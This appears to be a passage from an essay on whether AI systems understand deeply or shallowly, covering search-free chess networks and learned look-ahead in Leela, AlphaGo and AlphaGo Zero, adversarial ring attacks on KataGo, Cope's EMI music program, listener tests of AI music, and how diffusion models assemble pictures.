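The network did less well against other programs, with a Lichess rating of 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggested that the two pools of players may not be comparable, and that the network makes occasional tactical mistakes, which programs exploit more reliably than people do. They also ran a tournament that shows how much search still improves play. It included Leela Chess Zero (Leela), an open-source engine that learned from self-play and normally combines a neural network with search.

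| Player | Search during play | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's network | none | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Leela's move-choosing network alone | none | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela | 400 simulations a move | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish 16 | 0.05 seconds for each legal move | 2711 | 99.8% |
| Stockfish 16 | 1.5 seconds a position | 2935 | 100% |

These players differ in training and input, so small gaps in the table mean little. But the same Leela network gains 566 points when search is added, and the DeepMind network finished 412 points behind the Stockfish setting used to train it.

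The network could also fail to finish games it was winning. If several moves all looked certain to win, it had no basis for choosing among them, and since it kept no memory of its previous moves, it could keep switching between winning plans. Ruoss and colleagues worked around this by letting Stockfish choose whenever the top five moves all scored above 99%. Because the network's input did not include earlier moves, it also couldn't detect when a position was about to occur for the third time, which makes the game a draw.

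The network still depended on search, but the search was done during training instead of during the game. Producing Stockfish's estimates for the training took the equivalent of 24 years on one processor. The network learned a compressed version of the results, much as a master's instincts come partly from analysis done long ago.

Learned judgment sometimes works better than calculation. A fortress is a defensive set-up that the stronger side cannot break into. A program that counts pieces may score it as a win for the stronger side, and searching further ahead doesn't help much, because that side makes no progress. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), by Leela's developers, describes a network that correctly evaluated one such position as a draw and found the only move that kept the draw.

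*Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* tested a similar network on positions very unlike its training data, and the network still consistently chose legal moves. It also adapted somewhat to Chess960, a variant that shuffles the back-row pieces at the start, but played it less well than programs that search. So the network passes the test of a case mildly outside its training data, with some loss of strength. Alpha-beta has less trouble with the shuffle because it calculates each new position afresh.

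### Whether such a network is only instinct

A chess network without search may do more than recognize patterns, because having many layers lets it compute in steps between the position and the move. Ruoss and colleagues found a hint of this when they compared small networks of equal size but different numbers of layers. Those with eight layers or more solved about 80% of puzzles, while those with two or four solved at most 55%.

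Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for look-ahead inside Leela's network with its external search switched off. The network has 15 layers and keeps a separate list of numbers for each of the 64 squares, so it is unusually easy to see where information sits. The researchers collected 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved but a smaller, weaker version could not, assuming these were the most likely to need look-ahead.

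In one of the puzzles, White gives up a knight on the square g6, a pawn captures it, and White's rook moves to h4 to give checkmate. If the network looks ahead, h4 should matter to its choice of the knight move, but it has no need to represent h4 if it merely recognises that such positions call for a knight sacrifice.

To find out, the researchers made a second version of each position with one small change that altered Leela's preferred move but had little effect on the weaker network. They ran Leela on the original and, partway through, replaced the numbers for a single square with those from the altered version. When they did this at the square where the player's second move would land, the odds of the correct first move fell. The average drop at the tenth layer was 1.88 on a logarithmic scale, enough to take a move from a probability of 50% to 13%. The average drop was only 0.55 for whichever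 other square mattered most in each puzzle, excluding the square of the first move and the altered square.

They found a component that carries information from the square of the later move back to the square of the first one. In over 10% of the puzzles, setting one number in that component to zero, out of about 1.5 million of its kind in the network, cut the odds of the correct move by at least as much as a drop in probability from 50% to 18%. They also trained a simple function to predict the player's second move from the network's internal numbers before the first had been played. Its prediction of the landing square was correct 92% of the time, compared with 15% for the same kind of function on a network with random numbers inside, so most of the information came from what Leela had learned.

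This is strong evidence because the researchers intervened on the network rather than only observing it. They acknowledge that it is limited, since they deliberately chose difficult puzzles, did not work out the full procedure, and followed one line of play without testing whether the network compares several.

Cruz (2025) took up the last point in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*. In puzzles with two good lines, disrupting the squares of one line often made the network switch to the other, as one would expect if it had considered both. Cruz also found faint traces of moves as far ahead as the seventh half-move. But the component that carries information backwards mattered a great deal when the opponent captured on the square of the first move, and much less in other kinds of puzzle. A general search procedure would work the same way in every kind of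 puzzle. The network appears to have several specialised ways of looking ahead, which are rather like heuristics.

The look-ahead does not always decide the move, either. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, extracted the move that Leela's network would choose if it stopped after each layer. In one puzzle the early layers favoured captures, a middle layer favoured checks, and only the last layer chose the winning knight sacrifice. But they also found 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer had the right move and the final output was wrong. Nearly half of these puzzles ended in checkmate.

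In most of the failures, the right move was part of a sacrifice and the network played a quiet move instead. It still showed signs of look-ahead, so it had apparently found the solution and then dropped it. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that a learned preference for safety overrides the solution in the last layers. When they adjusted the network's internal numbers to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. Playing safe is presumably right in most games, but it was the wrong choice in these positions. Leela's ordinary search usually corrects the mistake if it has enough time.

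So the network combines instinct with some planning at run time, at least in difficult positions. Its number of layers limits how far ahead it can plan, and its learned habits can override the result. Jenner and colleagues think that DeepMind's network, which is similar in design and strength, may also look ahead. If it does, nobody has yet shown that grandmaster chess is possible without any look-ahead. Training seems to produce some search even when engineers leave it out of the program.

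### Language models at the chessboard

General language models learn chess mostly from games and commentary in their training text. In Ruoss and colleagues' comparison, GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, an OpenAI model from 2023, was rated 1755 against other programs and solved 66.5% of the puzzles. This is respectable for a system trained to continue text, but far below any serious engine. GPT-4, a more capable model in most respects, struggled at the time to finish a game without making illegal moves.

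Later models can reason in words before they move. OpenAI's o3 won an exhibition tournament for language models in 2025, and in April 2026 *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* still called it the best reasoning model at chess. The paper also reported that no known language model had reached competition level by reasoning in words. In April these models were still far weaker than Stockfish, though general models have improved a great deal since then and the newest may play better.

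Ordinary language models struggle at chess because their training contains too little of it, not because of the kind of network they use. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024) trained language models on 3.1 billion chess positions and 54.3 billion move values. With search added, the models reached grandmaster level while considering about as many moves per turn as human grandmasters do.

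Hofstadter expected the best chess program to have general intelligence, and to prefer talking about poetry to playing chess. Today's language models can discuss poetry and explain why a bishop always stays on squares of one colour. Stockfish plays chess much better than they do, though it can't do either of these things.

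## Go: learned intuition joined to search

After Deep Blue's victory, Go was the obvious next target, but the methods that had worked for chess failed at it. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossing points of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones never move, but a player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

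### Why the chess recipe failed

Go is hard to search partly because a player has about 250 moves to choose from, compared with about 35 in chess (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016, *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*). At Deep Blue's top speed, an ideally pruned search that takes twenty seconds in chess would take four weeks in Go.

Scoring a position is an even bigger problem. Counting pieces works fairly well in chess. In *Go-bot, Go*, Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014) explained that a single stone in Go is worth little, and that the score depends on which groups the players will eventually capture, which may not become clear until much later. Human experts judge this by looking at the whole board, and nobody could write their judgement down as a formula.

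In 2006 the programmer Rémi Coulom avoided the formula with a method called Monte Carlo tree search. From a given position, his program plays random moves for both sides until the game ends, repeats this thousands of times and counts the wins. If Black wins 73% of the random games that follow move A and 54% of those that follow move B, then A is probably better. The program plays more games from the moves that are doing well, so it builds a tree of the most promising lines.

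It works surprisingly well for a method that needs only the rules. In 2009 Schaeffer and colleagues' program Fuego used it to beat Chou Chun-hsun, one of the world's best players, on a small 9-by-9 board. On the full board, the best programs had only reached the level of strong amateurs by 2014. One of them, Crazy Stone, had beaten a top professional, but only with a head start of four stones. In 2014 Coulom, who disliked making predictions, guessed that a program might need another ten years to win without a head start, but one did so in 2015.

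### AlphaGo: two networks and a search

That program was DeepMind's AlphaGo. It kept the tree search but guided it with neural networks, which supplied the judgement nobody had been able to write down.

A policy network proposes moves by giving each legal move in a position a probability. The team trained it on about 30 million positions from games between strong players on an internet server, until it could predict the player's move 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best previous program. They then improved a copy of the network by having it play against earlier versions of itself. Without any search, this copy won 85% of its games against Pachi, a program that ran 100,000 simulated games before each move.

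A value network estimates who is winning. When the team first trained it on complete human games, it memorised how those games ended and did poorly on new ones, because neighbouring positions in a game are almost identical and share the same result. They solved this by generating over 30 million games of self-play and training it on just one position from each.

The search connects the two. It runs thousands of simulations, each of which starts from the current position and follows the tree down. At every branch, it takes the move with the highest value of

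Q + c × P × √T / (1 + N)

Here Q is the average result of the simulations that have tried the move, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. P is the policy network's probability for the move, N is the number of times the search has tried it, and T is the total number of tries for all moves at that branch. The constant c sets how much the search explores. The second part of the formula is a bonus for moves that the policy network favours and the search has rarely tried.

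Suppose c is 1 and the search has run 100 simulations, so that √T is 10.

| Move | P | N | Q | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 74 | +0.20 | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| B | 0.25 | 24 | +0.15 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.15 | 2 | −0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

Move A has the best results, but the next simulation tries C, because two attempts are too few to dismiss it. Suppose this third attempt scores −0.40. C's average falls to −0.20, its bonus shrinks to 0.38 and its total drops to 0.18, so the search goes back to A. The search therefore tries moves that the policy network undervalues, but spends little time on bad ones.

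When a simulation reaches a position that is new to the tree, AlphaGo scores it by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of one quick playout. It then updates Q, the average score, for every move that led to that position. When the search ends, it plays the move it tried most often, because a high average from a few tries may be luck.

In October 2015 AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in formal games, although Fan won two of five faster informal games. In March 2016 a stronger version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1. Silver and colleagues reported that AlphaGo had examined thousands of times fewer positions against Fan than Deep Blue had against Kasparov. AlphaGo made up for this by choosing and scoring positions better, an approach the researchers thought was perhaps closer to how people play.

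### AlphaGo Zero: training the network on its own search

In October 2017, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, described AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned without human games. AlphaGo had started from such games, so it may have mostly borrowed human understanding. The researchers gave AlphaGo Zero the rules and the fact that a rotated or reflected board is equivalent to the original. It uses a single network to output both the move probabilities and the estimate of who is winning, and it doesn't use random playouts.

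Its network begins with random numbers, so its first games are nonsense. Before each move it runs 1,600 simulations, and it records what fraction of them went to each move. When the game ends, it also records who won. Training then changes the network in two ways. It pulls the move probabilities towards the fractions from the search, and it pulls the estimate of who is winning towards the actual result. In symbols, training reduces

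(z − v)² − Σ π log p

where *v* is the network's estimate, *z* is the result (+1 or −1), *p* is the network's probability for each move and π is the search's fraction for that move. (A small extra term discourages very large numbers in the network.) If the network gave a move 10% and the search spent 40% of its simulations on it, training raises the 10%.

This works because the search checks some of the consequences of moves, so it usually chooses better than the network does on its own. The network is thus always learning from a somewhat stronger player. As the network improves, the search it guides improves too and provides a better target for the next round. To keep play from getting worse, the team let a new network produce training games only after it had won more than 55% of 400 games against the current best one.

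After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was greedily capturing stones, as human beginners do. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100–0. By then it had played 4.9 million games against itself. A person who played five games a day for fifty years would play about 90,000, so AlphaGo Zero was not very intelligent by Chollet's measure of learning efficiency.

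AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard human sequences and later chose some new ones instead. But it learned in a different order from people. It mastered ladders only late in its training, though they are among the first things beginners learn. In a ladder, one player keeps threatening to capture a few stones and the other keeps extending them, in a zigzag that may cross the whole board. A beginner can often see how a ladder will end by looking along the diagonal.

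DeepMind's AlphaZero used the same approach to learn Go, chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. *Truth From Zero* (2017) recounts that AlphaZero won 28 of 100 chess games against Stockfish and drew the rest. The learning method was therefore fairly general, but each trained network could play only the game it had learned.

### What the network can do alone

A program plays without search by picking the move to which its network gives the highest probability. Silver and colleagues tested a larger version of AlphaGo Zero with and without search after forty days of training, and the 2016 paper contains the same comparison for the original AlphaGo.

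| Program | Network alone | With search |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo on one machine (2016) | 1517 | 2890 |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | 3055 | 5185 |

The full AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui had a rating of 3144 when it ran on many machines, and AlphaGo Zero's network alone was almost as strong. Learned intuition is therefore enough for professional Go, but it falls far short of the best play, since adding search raised AlphaGo Zero's rating by 2,130 points. By the usual rating formula, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the complete program, although nobody can measure so large a gap accurately.

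However, the network learned its intuition from search, as DeepMind's chess network did, and it may also look ahead internally, as Leela's does. Its rating therefore shows how much a network can learn from past calculation, but not that anyone could learn to play Go at this level without calculating.

### Deeper than Deep Blue?

Yudkowsky noted in his 2021 debate with Ngo that Go had surprised many people because they expected it to need deeper thought than chess. He believed that AlphaGo probably did think in "a legitimately deeper way" than Deep Blue, but that the difference was smaller than Hofstadter had thought necessary. Ngo said that people could reasonably have judged Go by the most similar task, chess, and expected shallow methods to work for it too. Yudkowsky answered that the chess techniques had already failed at Go, and that the field had needed new ones.

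His judgement seems right if "deeper" refers to abstraction. People chose the features Deep Blue used to evaluate a position, whereas AlphaGo's networks learned theirs and could sensibly evaluate whole boards that nobody had seen before. AlphaGo was no deeper in other senses, since Deep Blue planned at least as much and neither program could do anything outside its game. AlphaGo also could not step back from the game, an ability Hofstadter had thought necessary.

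The networks might still have learned the same concepts as human players, such as when a group of stones is safe. For several years the results gave no reason to doubt this.

### How a weak player beats a superhuman one

KataGo is a free program built on AlphaGo Zero's method, and professionals use it to analyse their games. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary solely to find KataGo's weaknesses. The adversary played over a million games against fixed copies of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When searching for a move, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

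The first adversary exploited a technicality in the scoring rules for computer play, under which a player gets no points for territory that still contains stray enemy stones. It got KataGo to pass, and so end the game, while such stones remained. The trick worked almost every time against KataGo without search, but a modest amount of search defeated it. The team then blocked it with a hand-written rule and trained another adversary.

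This adversary found a more serious weakness. It leads KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group of the adversary's stones, and meanwhile surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could usually save the ring if it responded in time, but it plays elsewhere. For most of the game, it estimates its chance of winning at above 99%. The estimate often collapses only one move before the adversary captures the entire ring, when the game is already lost.

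The adversary won all 1,000 games when KataGo played without search. It won 97.3% of games when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations per move, enough search to make KataGo much stronger than any person at ordinary Go. With ten million simulations per move, which take over an hour on good home hardware, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. Yet the adversary is a terrible Go player, and human amateurs beat it even though KataGo beats every amateur.

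People can use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned it by studying the adversary's games. Without a computer's help, he won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program that someone else was running on a public server. He even won after giving the program a nine-stone head start, which would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Other people have since used the method against several other leading programs.

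Kasparov may have beaten Deep Blue in a similar way, as Davis suggested. But Go players had studied KataGo for years without noticing the ring before another program found it.

### Attempts to repair it

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from positions with rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning. But in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained new adversaries against the repaired program, and one won 65% of its games against the December 2023 version when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations per move. With 65,536 simulations, that adversary's win rate fell to 27%, according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary by FAR.AI, the nonprofit that led the work. Wu then added more training positions, but another adversary, using a larger, more oblong ring, won 56% of its games against the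 May 2024 version at 65,536 simulations.

Next, in each of nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues trained the defender against the latest adversary and then the adversary against the new defender. The final defender reliably beat the adversaries from earlier rounds, but still lost 42% of its games to the last one at 65,536 simulations. A separate adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defender, won 81% of its games at 512 simulations but only 4% at 4,096. Both adversaries still used rings. The rings look much alike to people, who find them all about equally easy to deal with.

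Tseng and colleagues also tested whether the network's design caused the weakness. KataGo's network is convolutional, so each layer mostly combines information from neighbouring points. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local procedure for deciding whether a group is safe, and that this procedure might fail on larger groups. A ring could plausibly cause such a failure, since a count passed from stone to stone could go all the way round and include the same points twice. To test this, they built a strong Go program around a vision transformer, a design in which distant points can influence each other directly. An adversary beat it in 78% of games, again with a ring.

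That makes self-play a more likely cause. When a program plays against itself, both sides misjudge rings in the same way, so neither side tries to exploit the mistake and the training games seldom reveal it.

One new attack, which doesn't involve rings, gets KataGo to give away two stones as if it could then take one back, although the rule against repeating a position forbids the recapture. KataGo had trained under that rule, and its input marks the forbidden points. The attack won 91% of games against KataGo at 512 simulations but did worse against deeper search.

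Researchers can now look for such failures with less computation. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that finds situations in which a game-playing system does badly. It does not require training an adversary.

### A missing concept or an ordinary blind spot?

One interpretation is that KataGo never grasped a concept that amateurs have. A person who knows the rule of capture knows that it applies to a group of any shape, so they need no special lesson about rings. Tseng and colleagues lean this way, writing that the best programs fail to represent a feature that amateurs easily learn. On this account, KataGo has learned many patterns that indicate which groups are safe, and they give the right answer for nearly every shape that comes up in normal play. A ring is mildly outside its training data, and KataGo fails on it, as Yudkowsky's test for shallow understanding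 would predict.

The other reading is that every player has exploitable gaps and KataGo is the one researchers have examined most closely. Nobody can play Go perfectly, so weaknesses must exist. The adversary had a million games to find one in an opponent that never changed. No human champion has faced anything like that. If researchers could train a program for a million games against a Lee Sedol who never learned from them, it might well find an absurd-looking strategy that beat him every time. Optical illusions suggest that people have faults of this kind.

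This second argument explains why KataGo has some weakness better than it explains why KataGo has this one. We would expect a superhuman player's remaining gaps to be subtle, but a ring is large and in plain view, and the adversary that exploits it is otherwise hopeless at Go. The extra training taught KataGo to handle the rings it was shown but not the general idea, since the next adversary still won with rings of a slightly different shape.

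People can also correct for a blind spot once it is explained to them. Someone fooled by an optical illusion can measure the lines and stop relying on appearances, and a novice can learn from a short explanation to defend against the ring. KataGo cannot use an explanation, and after losing to the trick in one game, it plays the next the same way. Part of this difference comes from KataGo no longer learning, which is a separate issue from whether it understands Go.

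It is also unclear how much the attacks have in common. In an online discussion of *Beyond the Board*, the writer Gwern Branwen suggested that some of them might work by delaying the disaster past the point the network can predict. That would be a limit on look-ahead rather than a missing concept. Wu replied that the attacks on the arms-race defender and on the transformer were still ring attacks. His reply supports the idea of a single underlying fault, although the trick with the two gift stones needs another explanation.

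KataGo probably lacks the general idea of a safe group but has a very good substitute for it. The substitute was enough to beat every professional who played normal Go, so beating them does not require the concept. Avoiding defeat by an opponent who looks for mistakes is harder, and patterns learned through self-play have not been enough for that.

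## Music and pictures: pleasing people without a shared life

We can judge a Go program by whether it wins. Music and pictures have no comparable test, so it is less clear what it would mean for a program to be superhuman at them. A program might qualify if people mistook its work for a person's, or if they preferred its work to human work without knowing the source of either. It might qualify by output alone, since a program can make more songs in a day than most people write in a lifetime. Or it might have to found a style that other artists take up, as the Impressionists did.

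These achievements don't necessarily go together. A dice game attributed to Mozart can produce enormous output with almost no thought. David Cope explained in *Recombinant Music* (1991) that the player throws two dice for each of sixteen bars and looks up the result in a table that lists eleven options per bar. The table yields 11^16 pieces, or about 46 quadrillion, but nobody takes that as a sign of great musical ability.

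Hofstadter believed that great music required much more than this. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* he wrote that a program would have to make its own way through the world, and know the loneliness of a chilly night, before it could write music like the masters'. A program he came across in 1995 shook him, but when he conceded in 1996 that chess didn't require thought, he still believed that music did.

### How EMI recombined Mozart

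The program was EMI, short for Experiments in Musical Intelligence. Cope, a composer who taught at the University of California, Santa Cruz, began it in the early 1980s because he was stuck on an opera, according to UC Santa Cruz's *Can Computers Compose?*

The bars in the dice game fit together because their composer wrote them to. Mozart did not write his sonatas that way, and when Cope shuffled single beats from two of them at random, he got gibberish. EMI therefore needs rules for what to keep whole and what can follow what.

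EMI begins by looking for signatures, short patterns that recur in a composer's works and help people recognise the style. They seldom recur exactly, so EMI compares the distances between notes instead of the notes themselves. For example, one bar of a Mozart sonata has the melody C C B C E C♯ D, and the next has a rest followed by D C♯ D F D♯ E. The two bars share few notes. But measured in half steps (the distance from one piano key to the next), the first melody moves by 0, −1, +1, +4, −3, +1 and the second by 0, −1, +1, +3, −2, +1, with the rest counting as 0. If EMI lets each distance differ by up to one half step, the bars match. Cope had to set this tolerance carefully, because a strict setting misses real signatures and a loose one accepts patterns unrelated to the composer's style.

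The signatures usually lasted two beats or more and came near the ends of phrases. EMI keeps them whole and in place, then cuts up the rest of the music and labels each fragment by its role in the harmony. One fragment might rest on the home chord, and another on the dominant, which makes listeners expect a return to the home chord. The labels can also record the style of the accompaniment or whether a fragment ends a phrase.

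To compose, EMI takes the sequence of labels from one original piece and fills each position with a random fragment that has the same label. Cope borrowed this step from programs that build sentences out of stored phrases. Finally, EMI shifts fragments up or down in pitch so that the melody moves in small steps, as Mozart's does, and repeats material about as often as the originals do.

Cope supplied a lot of the judgement. He picked source pieces that were similar enough to combine, and for one Mozart movement he decided which phrases would repeat. He gave much of the credit to the classical masters, whom he called EMI's teachers.

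### Mistaking a program for Bach

In October 1997 the pianist Winifred Kerner played three short pieces to an audience at the University of Oregon. One was by Bach, one by EMI in Bach's style, and one by her husband, Steve Larson, who taught music theory there. The listeners decided that EMI's piece was the genuine Bach and that Larson's was the computer's, as Johnson (1997) reported in *Music by the numbers*.

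One vote on three pieces is weak evidence, and Johnson didn't report the size of the audience or the margin. Hofstadter, who presided over the contest, ran similar tests in many of his lectures. He wrote in *Sounds Like Bach* that about two thirds of the audience usually identified the real Bach, so EMI did better than usual in Oregon. It did even better at the Eastman School of Music, where nearly all the composition and theory teachers thought that an EMI mazurka was by Chopin and that a real Chopin mazurka was by the computer.

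The resemblance faded in longer passages. Hofstadter told Johnson that three seconds of EMI sounded like Bach to him but that twenty or thirty seconds made no sense, like random lines from a Keats sonnet. Linda Burman-Hall, who had performed an EMI piano concerto in the style of Mozart, thought the program did best with restrained, logical composers and worse with less predictable ones such as Beethoven. This is roughly what one would expect from EMI's rules, which make each fragment fit its neighbours and its place in the piece but don't develop a musical idea from beginning to end.

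Even so, EMI upset Hofstadter. He had long accepted that people might be machines, but it troubled him that something thousands or even millions of times simpler than a brain might write music that moved him deeply. In his gloomier moods he wondered whether Chopin, music itself, or the human mind was much shallower than he had thought.

None of these conclusions follows from EMI alone, because its phrases came from Chopin or Mozart, just as every clever remark in Block's imaginary conversation machine came from a programmer. A listener who is moved may be responding to depth that a person put there. Hofstadter found only a little comfort in EMI's dependence on real composers. If reshuffled phrases can still move people, then much of music's effect comes from the phrases and the ordinary rules for joining them, and less comes from what the composer meant by the whole. EMI is fairly good evidence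 for this milder version of his second conclusion, at least for short pieces in familiar styles.

### Can listeners tell?

EMI wrote notes for people to perform. Services such as Suno and Udio turn a written description into a finished recording, often with singing, and many more people have judged their music than judged EMI's.

The best-known test comes from the French streaming company Deezer (2025). The polling firm Ipsos played three tracks, two by AI and one by people, to 9,000 adults in eight countries, and 97% got at least one wrong, which Ipsos counted as failing. Only 3% got all three right, compared with the 12.5% expected from tossing a coin for each track, so something about these tracks must have misled people. A test with three tracks can't show how well people do in general.

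*Echoes of Humanity* (Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues, 2025) reports a more careful test. The researchers collected Suno songs that users had posted on Reddit, and songs by independent musicians from a collection that predates Suno. The 308 listeners who passed an attention check each heard four pairs of songs, with one AI song in each pair. They could also answer that both songs were by AI, that neither was, or that they couldn't tell. When the researchers paired songs at random, 53% of the answers that named one song were right, which is no better than chance. When the two songs sounded alike, 66% of these answers were right, rising to 75% for songs with lyrics.

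An AI song is easier to tell from a human one when the two are similar, presumably because a rock song and an electronic one differ in so many ways that people are distracted from the signs of a machine. Listeners who had played an instrument for more than ten years did better, as did those who already knew about AI music. So AI songs often fool casual listeners, but they contain clues that people can find by comparing songs carefully.

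*Mathematical Foundations of Polyphonic Music Generation via Structural Inductive Bias* (2026) describes a smaller experiment with a program that imitates Beethoven. Of 53 participants, 30 thought a human had composed its piece. The paper counts this as a success because the result doesn't differ significantly from chance, but with so few participants, it is also consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 43% to 70%.

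*MUSEBENCH* (Liu, Meerza and colleagues, 2026) looked for faults in the music itself, using 361,000 human and AI tracks. It found that AI music still tends to contain unusual chord progressions and passages that no performer could physically play. One would expect such faults from a program that has learned from recordings and never played an instrument. Someone who has held a guitar would rarely write an unplayable guitar part by accident. Few listeners seem to notice these faults, however.

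### Which songs people like

Liking a song is different from guessing who made it. *Benchmarking Music Generation Models and Metrics via Human Preference Studies* (Grötschla, Solak and colleagues, 2025) asked more than 2,500 people which of two instrumental clips they preferred. Clips from the 2024 versions of Suno and Udio beat human recordings. However, the human recordings came from a site for independent musicians, so the models weren't compared with a composer like Chopin. Every clip also lasted only ten seconds, which is too short to reveal the aimlessness that Hofstadter heard in EMI's music.

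*Consumers Prefer AI Music Until They're Told It's AI* (Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement, 2026) reports a similar result with pop and electronic dance songs. Listeners who did not know a song's origin said they were more likely to play the AI songs again than the human ones. Klement's summary of the research, *Human musicians are doomed*, adds that the experiment had 1,248 participants, that the preference was slight, and that people would pay the same for either kind. Once listeners knew a song was by AI, they were less keen to hear it again and would pay less for it.

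Labels can distort these judgements by changing what listeners will admit to or how they experience the music. According to the University of Dayton's *Listeners say they hate AI music* (2026), 88% of consumers say they prefer music made by people, but after a minute of listening they rate a song as highly when it is labelled AI as when it is labelled human. They remain less willing to endorse the song in public when it is labelled AI. Music Business Worldwide's *Listeners engage less deeply with music labeled as AI* describes research in which the AI label made the experience itself poorer, even when a person had composed the music. In the 1990s, Cope noticed that people who thought an EMI piece was human were plainly moved and discussed what the composer meant, but would no longer admit to being moved once he told them the truth.

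The blind tests therefore suggest only that, for short clips and ordinary popular songs, people like AI music at least as much as the human music researchers have compared it with. These experiments did not include the best human music or measure whether people still loved the songs a year later.

By July 2026 Deezer was receiving 90,000 AI tracks a day, more than half of all new uploads, according to BGR's *AI-Generated Music Is Everywhere*. At three minutes each, that is about six months of music every day, but few people listen to it. KIOS's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) reported that AI songs made up less than 3% of Deezer's streams that spring, and that bots probably accounted for most of those. *Apple Music's Big AI Test* (Barmack, 2026) put AI at a third of new uploads and under 0.5% of listening. These numbers are weak evidence of whether people would enjoy the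 songs, because Deezer keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations and most listeners never come across them.

### How a diffusion model makes a picture

Many picture programs are diffusion models, which are neural networks trained to remove noise. To make a training example, the computer takes a picture x₀ and mixes it with random numbers:

x = √a × x₀ + √(1 − a) × noise

The picture is nearly clean when a is close to 1 and nearly pure static when a is close to 0. The network receives the noisy picture and the value of a, and gradient descent adjusts the network to estimate the clean picture as accurately as possible. Engineers repeat this with many pictures and amounts of noise.

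To make a new picture, the program starts from pure static. It runs the network, moves every dot slightly towards the network's estimate, and then repeats this with a slightly higher value of a. After many steps, no noise is left. Broad shapes usually emerge first and details last. If engineers train the network on pictures with captions, the program can also make a picture from a written description.

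Surprisingly, this produces new pictures. Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, explain that a network that did its job perfectly could only reproduce its training pictures. It would calculate how likely each training picture is to be the source of the noisy one, then move the noisy picture towards the average of them all, weighted by those likelihoods. Each step would bring the noisy picture closer to the most likely source, making that source even more likely, until the result was a copy.

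Their simplest example is a training set of just two pictures, one all white and one all black. Let +1 stand for white and −1 for black, and suppose the process is halfway, with a at 0.5. The odds that a noisy picture came from the white one are then

e^(2√a × S / (1 − a))

where S is the sum of its dots. If the picture has nine dots that average only +0.1, S is 0.9 and the odds are about 13 to 1, so the white picture is already 93% likely. With thousands of dots, the slightest lean towards white makes it practically certain, and the whole picture turns white.

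But many diffusion models use convolutional networks, which, like KataGo's, work mostly with neighbouring points. Each dot then changes according to a small patch around it. A patch of nine dots that averages +0.1 drifts towards white, while a patch across the picture that averages −0.1 drifts towards black. The finished picture has regions of both colours, so it matches neither training picture. With patches three dots wide, each dot only has to match the majority colour of its own patch, and a vast number of pictures satisfy that.

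Real training pictures contain eyes, sleeves and patches of sky instead of plain black and white. Since a convolutional network also applies the same rule everywhere in a picture, a patch from one corner of a training picture can turn up anywhere in a new one. Kamb and Ganguli call the result a patch mosaic. So in their theory, the model is original because it doesn't do its training task perfectly.

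### How well the theory fits

Kamb and Ganguli turned this idea into formulas that make pictures without any training, though they had to measure how large a patch the trained networks used at each stage. The patch shrank from a large part of the picture to less than about five pixels across. They then gave the formulas and the networks the same static and compared the resulting pictures.

The match was close for handwritten digits, clothes, faces and small photographs of objects. The median r² was between about 0.9 and 0.96 in most comparisons, where 1 would mean that the formulas accounted for all the variation in the network's picture. The theory predicts individual pictures, not just their general look, and it even predicts some of the mistakes. One network produced trousers with three legs, and so did the formulas, because in the late stages each leg takes shape without information about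 how many others there are.

These pictures were at most 32 dots wide, though, and the networks were small. Larger models also have attention, which lets distant parts of a picture influence each other directly. When Kamb and Ganguli tested a model with attention, the median r² fell to 0.77, still well above the 0.48 they got by assuming that the model only copies whole training pictures. In many cases the model seemed to have turned the jumble that the theory predicted into a recognisable object. Kamb and Ganguli don't yet have a theory of how it does this, so nobody knows how much of a modern picture program's work is patch assembly.

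Hofstadter summed up EMI's method as "chop up; reassemble", which also describes the small diffusion models. Cope designed EMI to work this way, but no one designed the diffusion models to. These models are a clear case of shallow cognition because they produce new and often sensible pictures from stored local patterns and a simple step repeated many times. Attention may add something deeper.

### Blind tests of pictures and prose

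Fooling people with a picture can be easy. Figueiredo and colleagues recount that in the 1960s Michael Noll used a computer to imitate a 1917 Mondrian painting made of short black lines, and viewers often couldn't tell which picture was the computer's.

In 2024 the blogger Scott Alexander asked readers to sort a much wider range of pictures, from Renaissance paintings to digital art, into human and AI work. About 11,000 people judged fifty pictures. Astral Codex Ten's *How Did You Do On The AI Art Turing Test?* reports a median score of 60%, when guessing would give 50%. Participants relied heavily on style, and tended to assume that anything resembling a nineteenth-century painting was by a human and that digital images were by AI.

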